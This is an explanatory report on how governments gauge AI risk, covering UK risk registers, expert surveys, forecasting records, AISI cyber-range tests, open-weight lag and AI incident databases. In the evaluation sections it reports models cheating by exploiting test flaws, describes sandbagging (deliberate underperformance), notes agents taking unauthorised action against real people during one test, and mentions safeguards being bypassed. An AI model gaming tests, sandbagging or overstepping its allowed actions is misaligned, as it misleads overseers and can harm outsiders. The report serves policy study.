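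The team built each assessment in three stages. It first gathered published evidence on the current state of the risk and had government and academic experts challenge it. It then looked ahead, using existing government scenarios and holding workshops to create new ones where none existed. Finally, it mapped which risks make others better or worse.

Instructions in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* let companies and local planners run a similar workshop:

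1. The group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, so that its members do not simply confirm what already worries them.
2. It writes short scenarios in which the risks combine, and keeps the most challenging one.
3. It follows the consequences outwards in rings, covering two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years.
4. It decides what to change, what to continue and what to close down, and chooses three priorities.

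The official example combines AI, cyber security and skills shortages. AI improves ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Firms try to hire more people to defend themselves, but too few workers are trained, so many firms remain exposed. A single department might not think of this, because one handles cyber security and another handles training.

The workshop instructions recommend starting with an exercise in which the group rejects nothing as too improbable. Officials compiling the register instead begin by discarding improbable versions of an event. The workshop's approach suits emerging risks better, because nobody yet knows which versions are improbable. But it gives a minister no way to decide which scenario to fund, and nobody can check the results later. If events that officials rated at 5% happen half the time, their estimates were wrong, but almost no outcome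 would disprove a statement that something "could" happen.

The mapping stage counts the connections between risks. Threats from hostile states had the most connections in total. The dominance of a few large technology companies affected 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affected it. The government concluded that tackling other problems would do little to reduce this dominance, so separate measures were needed. The counts are useful for prompting such questions, but they are a weak ranking of importance because each arrow on the map records only whether one risk reinforces or diminishes another, not how strongly.

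### What the AI chapter contains

The AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It covers biased decisions, attacks that corrupt training data, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and cyber attacks. It also covers job losses and the lower income tax revenue that would follow.

In the short term, the government expects that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, and that easier access to models could help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, it is unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder for them to agree on how to deal with misuse. A diagram links AI to other risks, such as organised crime and chemical or biological attacks.

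The chapter mentions that AI could outpace safety measures, but contains no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. In 2025, the government's main public document on long-term risks contained nothing about its view of that risk, even though officials were keeping a register of AI risks elsewhere.

Some of the evidence was also old. The chapter states that the computing power used to train AI models "is currently doubling every 3-4 months", citing a review from 2023. The government describes the analysis as a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. AI can change a great deal in four years, although that interval may be short enough for tracking biodiversity loss.

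### AI in the 2026 register

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July. It lists 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* names five of the seven new risks: interference in the democratic process; cyber attacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems; and a "digital resilience failure". The last is a mass computer outage like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled systems around the world.

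None of the seven risks is AI itself, though the Cabinet Office cites the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI as part of the background to the new cyber risks. The UK government's guide explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled attackers, but it still classes AI as a chronic risk.

Whenever officials update the register, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with acute events and make them worse. The owner of a water attack scenario, for instance, should consider whether AI now lets more people carry one out. This is a sensible way to handle a cause that affects many entries, but the published scores do not separate AI's contribution from other factors. The register gives the data centre attack a 5–25% likelihood, but does not show what the likelihood would be without AI.

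Warnings about loss of control have also reached the public by other routes. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, more than three years after Jones asked for something similar.

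### Other countries

Latvia's State Chancellery, which is legally required to maintain a national risk assessment, has prepared a catalogue of 48 types of threat. Like the British register, the catalogue defines each threat by a hazardous event, its probability and its consequences. It also describes several unlikely but severe threats, along with emerging risks that may matter later. Britain covers these in separate documents, one of them unpublished.

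American intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which concentrates on rivals and enemies. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* argues that the latest edition treats AI as a force that changes competition among all adversaries at once, rather than following the usual practice of judging what each can do with a particular capability. The edition describes China as the most capable competitor. Treating AI this way captures the breadth of its effects better than a single register entry could, but an assessment focused on adversaries is poorly suited to identifying accidental harm from AI, which can also be serious.

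Australia had no national risk assessment in September 2025, according to *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website. The article borrows the British method and uses assessments by 64 specialists of five AI threats, including loss of control and access to dangerous capabilities. It had to rely on expert judgement where the British would use records of past events, but it gives likelihoods and severities that a government could compare with those of its other risks. The UK has not published such estimates for AI.

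The specialists gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of causing significant harm in Australia within five years. The threshold for significant harm was low, at more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs. The article concludes that loss of control is therefore comparable to a pandemic in the British register, but the British figure is the chance of the full worst case, in which up to half the population falls ill.

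## Expert estimates where no frequencies exist

Specialists estimated the Australian figure for loss of control because there were no past cases to count. Governments can gather such estimates through structured expert elicitation, in which organisers ask every expert the same precise questions and combine the answers by a set rule.

The best-known way to collect expert estimates is the Delphi method, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s. The organisers choose a panel and ask each member privately how likely a defined event is within a fixed period, since nobody could ever show that a forecast without a deadline was wrong. They then show the panel the range of answers and the members' reasons, without names, and ask everyone again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons show when two people have understood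 a question differently.

After the last round, the organisers combine the answers, and their method can change the result a great deal. If nine experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. The median describes a typical member of the panel. The mean may be more useful to an official who cannot tell which expert is right, because it gives weight to the possibility that the tenth is.

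### The MIT panel's estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Members needed at least two years' work on AI risk or three substantial contributions to the field.

Panellists rated only the subdomains they said they knew well, out of 24 in the MIT taxonomy, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

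In later rounds, the panellists saw charts of the group's answers, one another's comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. One panellist doubted that any AI tool could yet create its own goals. Another expected systems to pursue the wrong goals even with safeguards, because developers were building models so quickly.

Under business as usual, the mean estimated probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

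| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes harm from accidents and from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

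Mitigation lowered the estimates for every risk, but all 24 stayed above 5%. The first three risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The researchers deliberately described the mitigations in a single sentence, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies. The results can suggest where experts think moderate efforts would help, such as in slowing a race between developers, but not what any particular law would achieve.

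The confidence intervals show how uncertain the panel's average is, but little about how much members disagreed. An average of 18% could come from broad agreement or from a split between people near zero and people near 50%. The researchers report that panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals.

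### What the word "catastrophic" covers

Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached any one of ten thresholds, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy, and a total surveillance state. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists were to use the highest level among them, according to the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study.

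A 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths, because a $100 billion loss also counts as a catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers worked on the study, accurately listed deaths, financial losses or the collapse of democracy in its announcement, but the list is easy to misread because the thresholds are so unequal. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules. By that measure, a million deaths are a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss.

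Gradual losses could also reach the financial threshold. One panellist, commenting on discrimination, doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years, although no single event would look like a catastrophe. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that. The change left a gap between levels, so a panellist who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose.

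Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm that an AI system causes or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula that estimates kidney function less accurately for some groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants. These patients might miss out anyway if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover. Two experts who agreed on every fact could therefore give very different answers to the survey, depending on which harm they counted.

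The format also makes very small probabilities awkward to express. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance would have to give it a tenth of a point out of 100. The average for every risk was above 5%, including exposure to toxic content, which one panellist thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Some of these percentages probably come from people placing a few points in the last box to acknowledge that a catastrophe was possible.

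MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The paper supports this with American guidelines on dam safety. The comparison is reasonable for a 10% chance of mass deaths but much weaker for gradual financial losses. Engineers can also inspect a dam and study past failures, while experts estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to study.

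The estimates are also hard to use in a risk register like the UK's. Every risk in the study falls between 5% and 25% under business as usual, which is a single likelihood band in the UK register. Officials who used these estimates would give all 24 risks the same likelihood score, from AI-assisted weapons to the mistreatment of AI systems.

### Who answers, and how far they agree

People who worry about AI are more likely to join a panel on its risks. The researchers accepted self-nominations. Only 163 of the 826 people they contacted directly or through colleagues' recommendations completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Only 12 worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies.

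Limiting people to subjects they know should improve the answers, but the panellists judged their own expertise. On average, each claimed to be an expert on about eight of the 24 risks. Specialists may also think their own subject unusually dangerous. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the panellists chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only 20th in the severity ratings, which came from people who claimed expertise in it.

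The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. The researchers found their results broadly consistent with public forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test, since a panel estimate of 20% would pass if the platforms' forecast were 2%.

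Panellists agreed much more about who is affected and who should act. They rated AI users and the public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as most responsible for reducing the risks. The study's strict definition of consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The panel met that standard in 81% of the cases where it rated a group "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it rated a group "moderately vulnerable". Governments can rely on these judgements more than on the probabilities when deciding whom to protect first, though who should be responsible is partly a question of values.

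### Loss of control in the Australian survey

The Australian estimate of 10–20% came from a survey by Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for an Australian AI law. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) presented the survey as new evidence while the governing Labor party was divided over regulation. The panel was small and the organisers had a stake in the result, though that doesn't make the answers wrong.

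The survey in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) first asked experts how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, then how bad the harm would be. For loss of control, 18% of the experts put the likelihood at 55% or more, far above the published range, so they disagreed widely about it. They agreed more about severity, and 54% thought the harm would be catastrophic if it happened, meaning over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. The MIT threshold for deaths was a thousand times higher.

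The survey's percentages match the scale that British intelligence analysts use, which labels 10–20% "highly unlikely". The Strategist describes the same range as "far from a remote chance". Both descriptions fit the range, but they would probably give a minister quite different impressions.

The two surveys also conflict. The MIT panel gave about a 17% chance that AI systems pursuing their own goals would cause a catastrophe somewhere in the world under business as usual. Australia's proportional share of a $100 billion global loss would be more than a billion US dollars, far above the A$20 million that counted as moderate harm in the Australian survey. Moderate harm in Australia should therefore be much more likely than a global catastrophe, yet the two estimates are almost the same. The surveys define the risk differently, which may explain part of this, but respondents may also be expressing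 a general level of worry more than a calculation.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters debated risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, with prizes for accuracy. The organisers hoped the two groups would converge on shared estimates, but the groups mostly did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

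By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

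Most of the biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) did not expect AI to cross one critical threshold before 2030, but the institute found that it had done so in early 2025. The 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times more likely.

Raising every forecast in response would be a mistake. The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, specialists expected machines to capture 60 times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the machines actually captured. None of the questions with known outcomes measured harm from AI. Harm depends on how people use AI and how well others defend against it, so experts who underestimated AI's abilities could still overestimate the damage.

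The tournament's results are a good reason for governments to combine experts' forecasts instead of relying on one adviser. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Governments cannot depend on this rule to warn of an emerging risk, because it will be wrong whenever something new happens.

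Accuracy on the short-term questions also didn't show whose forecasts of distant catastrophes to trust. Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy had almost no relationship to how much long-term risk they predicted.

The MIT estimates can be checked in 2030. The panel's average probabilities imply that about 2.5 of the 24 risks will reach the catastrophic level. The five risks in the table contribute 0.9 to that total, the other 13 at 10% or more contribute at least 1.3, and the remaining six contribute at least 0.3. The expected total is the same even if the risks are linked, but links make the result harder to interpret. If the risks tend to happen together, the most likely outcome could be no catastrophes, with a small chance of many. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the panel's estimates but wouldn't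 disprove them.

### A synthesis without probabilities

The International AI Safety Report reviews the published research and uses expert judgement to explain how strong the evidence for each risk is, without producing an overall probability. The countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK asked for the series. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition.

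Bengio and colleagues state that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the report's advisory panel. This is often described as the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The independent experts had full control over the content, so a nomination does not mean that a government agrees with the findings. The British government commissioned the report, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the report's secretariat is part of the UK's AI Security Institute.

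The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how to manage them, so it can treat risks with very different kinds of evidence separately. There are documented cases of harm from fraud. For loss of control, there are experiments in which AI systems acted against the goals they had been given, and experts disagree about what these imply for the real world. A Delphi study would average the experts' estimates, while a synthesis can explain what they disagree about and what evidence might settle it.

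This method can make a risk that few people have researched look minor because there is little to review, and readers have to trust the writers' choice of studies. The report makes no policy recommendations, and an official cannot enter "experts disagree" in a risk register or use it to decide between spending on AI and spending on flood defences. The report is mainly useful for giving governments, especially those without their own AI specialists, a common account of the facts before they argue about policy.

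The panels and the report also draw on some of the same people. At least six of the Safety Report's writers co-wrote the MIT study, and most of the study's co-authors served on its panel. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, who led the Australian survey, also co-wrote the MIT study. When these sources agree, a government should not treat them as three independent confirmations.

Expert panels could become more useful to governments if organisers repeated them with the same questions. A poorly worded threshold distorts answers in much the same way each year, so a change between years could still be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to track one panel's predictions of AI progress over time. A similar panel on AI harms would need to keep its definitions and most of its members, since replacing either could move the average estimate even if the risk had not changed.

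## Testing AI models for early warning

Governments can use capability evaluations to find out what an AI model can do now, whereas nobody can check an expert panel's estimate for 2030 until that year. For example, if no model could break into a particular simulated company network in the summer but two can by the autumn, officials have early evidence about attacks that no criminal has yet carried out.

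The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Late in 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes, they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and, according to AISI, concluded that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability.

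### How testers turn a model into a warning

Testers first need access to the models. AISI gets some models before their release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off so that it can find out what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

Companies grant this access voluntarily, and politics can interrupt it. In September 2026 President Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The British government raised the matter with the White House, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that AISI again receives major American models before release.

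The testers then choose a threat, usually one where a model might replace scarce expertise, and a safe task to stand in for it. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, so testers use science questions and harmless laboratory work. The government's summary of two years of this testing, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), states that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at lab work they could not do before. These tasks are still very different from making a weapon. In cyber security, the stand-in is much closer to the threat, because a simulated network, known as a cyber range, can run the same software as a real one.

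Each test produces a score, such as the share of attempts that succeed. One score means little by itself, so testers run the same tasks on successive models and look for a trend.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network's protections included separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

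Unlike earlier AISI ranges, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Each model received the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems, but no hints. A run counted as a success only if the model submitted the correct administrator credential, so the result did not depend on anyone's judgement.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, all released between July and November 2026.

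| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty, but the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters for a warning.

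The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had no security team, human or AI, and it was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services on which most organisations rely. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models therefore started as if an attacker had already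 got inside.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, which seems likely, the setup error does little to change the comparison between it and the newer models. But the error means the test cannot show that a model could get into such a network from outside. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

AISI describes the scores as the models' minimum capability, because more computing power, better supporting software or a human helper might improve them. That is fair for the network AISI used, but not for one with active defenders, where the same models might do worse.

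### The trend across models

In 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2025, they completed about 50%, and a model finished an expert-level task for the first time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI.

These tasks test single skills, so AISI built ranges that require dozens of steps in sequence. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

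Ten attempts are too few to show that a jump from three successes to six reflects a doubling of ability. A model with a constant 45% chance of success on each attempt would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, to two models that solved it in every completed run is far too large to explain by luck.

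AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without human help. In December 2025 the government estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months. By April 2026 AISI had lowered the estimate to four months, which implies eightfold growth in a year instead of about 2.8-fold. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported that the business secretary, Liz Kendall, used the four-month figure to urge companies to prepare.

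The UK's risk register looks two years ahead for malicious attacks, and over that period the two rates give growth of eight times and 64 times. Neither is a reliable forecast, and both describe one narrow set of cyber tasks, not AI ability in general. But AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro.

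Measuring a trend also requires a test that some models fail. Two models now solve Zero Energy every time, so it cannot measure how much better the next model is. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI wrote that models may beat new ranges before their designers have finished building them.

### What can distort a score

Testers usually cap how much computing power an AI agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or computing power. Part of any published trend could therefore come from testers using larger computing budgets. A low cap could also lead a government to miss a danger, since a well-funded attacker would not face the same limit.

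Models can also cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is unless testers read the records of each run.

The opposite error, which researchers call sandbagging, occurs when a model deliberately does worse than it could. This is the more serious problem for an early-warning system because it gives false reassurance. A low score looks the same whether the model cannot do the task or is holding back. AISI tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an exercise published in December 2025.

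The tests themselves carry some danger. In one AISI evaluation, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since tightened the security of its testing.

### From capability to risk

Even an accurate score measures only one part of a risk. The number of successful attacks in a year depends on both the number of attempts and how often they succeed. If criminals make 1,000 serious attempts on companies and 2% succeed, there are 20 successful attacks. If cheap AI tools then raise the number of attempts to 10,000 while better defences cut the success rate to 0.5%, there are 50. A test like Zero Energy gives officials evidence about the success rate in one unusual network, so they need other sources for the number of attempts and for success rates in other networks.

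Kendall argued in a letter to business leaders that the most serious attacks had always relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI was changing this. At a median of $168 per success, cost would exclude few people. But an attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards, gain initial access to the network and avoid detection. AISI cannot measure how many people want to do this, so that evidence has to come from police, intelligence agencies and victims' reports.

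Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

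He did not say how large a share, so an official revising the register's 5–25% likelihood of a data centre attack would know to raise it but not by how much. Defenders can also use the same models. Two government pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems.

**How widely the model is available.** The public version of a model has safeguards that the tested version lacked. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try many times, and the remaining protection depends on the company detecting and blocking the account. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

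Readers can easily confuse capability with risk when they see OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber security. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI judged that its results supported this rating for both Astra models. OpenAI still released them, with safeguards, so the rating describes what the models could do without protection, not how much damage they will cause.

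### Measuring warning time

The safeguards on a closed model work only because its developer runs it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove or bypass its restrictions. The time open models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long officials have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to almost anyone.

On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated this delay at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to its *Open-weight models* page. In July, AISI had reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups probably used different tests, so the small difference between their estimates is not surprising.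 AISI's finding that the gap has narrowed is more worrying.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Epoch estimates that an open model will match its cyber ability in March or April 2027. The NCSC expects this to happen during 2027 but uses a shorter delay of four to six months, so it could happen as early as January. When AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, at least two months of the warning time had passed. If the next range also takes five months to build, that would use up most of the warning time for the next model.

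The delay could be longer than estimated if Chinese companies, which make the best open models, stop publishing them. There could be no delay at all if someone steals a closed model. The estimate is also an average over many tasks, and open models may take longer to match the particular skills that Zero Energy required. AISI could check this by running every new open model on The Last Ones, which a closed model first solved in April, and recording the date when one succeeds.

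Defenders also need time to prepare. Epoch AI reported in late October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the security fixes. Haigh advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Can outsiders check a developer's own assessment?

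Government testers mostly examine what a model can do. Whether a company can control the models it uses internally also depends on its monitoring and on unreleased systems, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic publishes its own assessment of these dangers in a risk report. In the 2026 edition, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July.

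METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR gave less weight to safeguards and to the training meant to keep the models aligned. The reassurance is therefore temporary, since the next model will be more capable.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. A "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably give the same rating when the risk was higher.

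Anthropic showed METR's reviewers examples that it withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review can therefore improve on a company's account, but only if the reviewers see more than the public does, which means other researchers cannot fully check their conclusions.

The terms of access vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

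A November study, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, was less open. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. The second reason is serious because a detailed account could add to the danger METR was measuring.

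AISI and CAISI may be better placed to handle such material, since companies already trust them with unreleased models, and some developers now have a legal duty to send risk assessments to officials. But neither institute can examine everything. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment.

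## Public databases of AI incidents

Governments can find out what AI systems have already done from public databases, which collect incidents mainly from the news. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor; and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

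### From news report to database entry

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles about AI failures through a web form. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. By spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, though some run keyword searches.

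*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) has editors check whether a specific event happened, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not investigate whether each claim is true, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

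The OECD automates the whole process. A news company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens to the roughly 1,000 AI-related events this produces each day:

1. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
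2. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
3. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from prominent outlets.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

None of these steps requires a person to read the story, and the OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

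AIAAIC, like the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from the public, and volunteers edit them.

### What counts as one incident

Suppose a criminal clones a man's voice to persuade his mother to transfer her savings, but a bank clerk stops her. The AI Incident Database would record this as an incident, because it includes near misses in which something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The OECD would record it as a hazard. AIAAIC would probably record it as an incident, since its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers sudden public events that cause "or potentially" cause harm.

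The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies its hazard category very broadly. By spring 2026, hazards made up 37% of all entries. On 3 December 2026, the monitor listed nine entries dated the day before. Six were hazards, and five of those were warnings from officials or public figures. In one, the Greek prime minister told students about the dangers of deepfakes. In another, Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and the monitor recorded the type of harm as "Physical (death)". An official who searched for AI-related deaths without excluding hazards would find Musk's remarks among the results.

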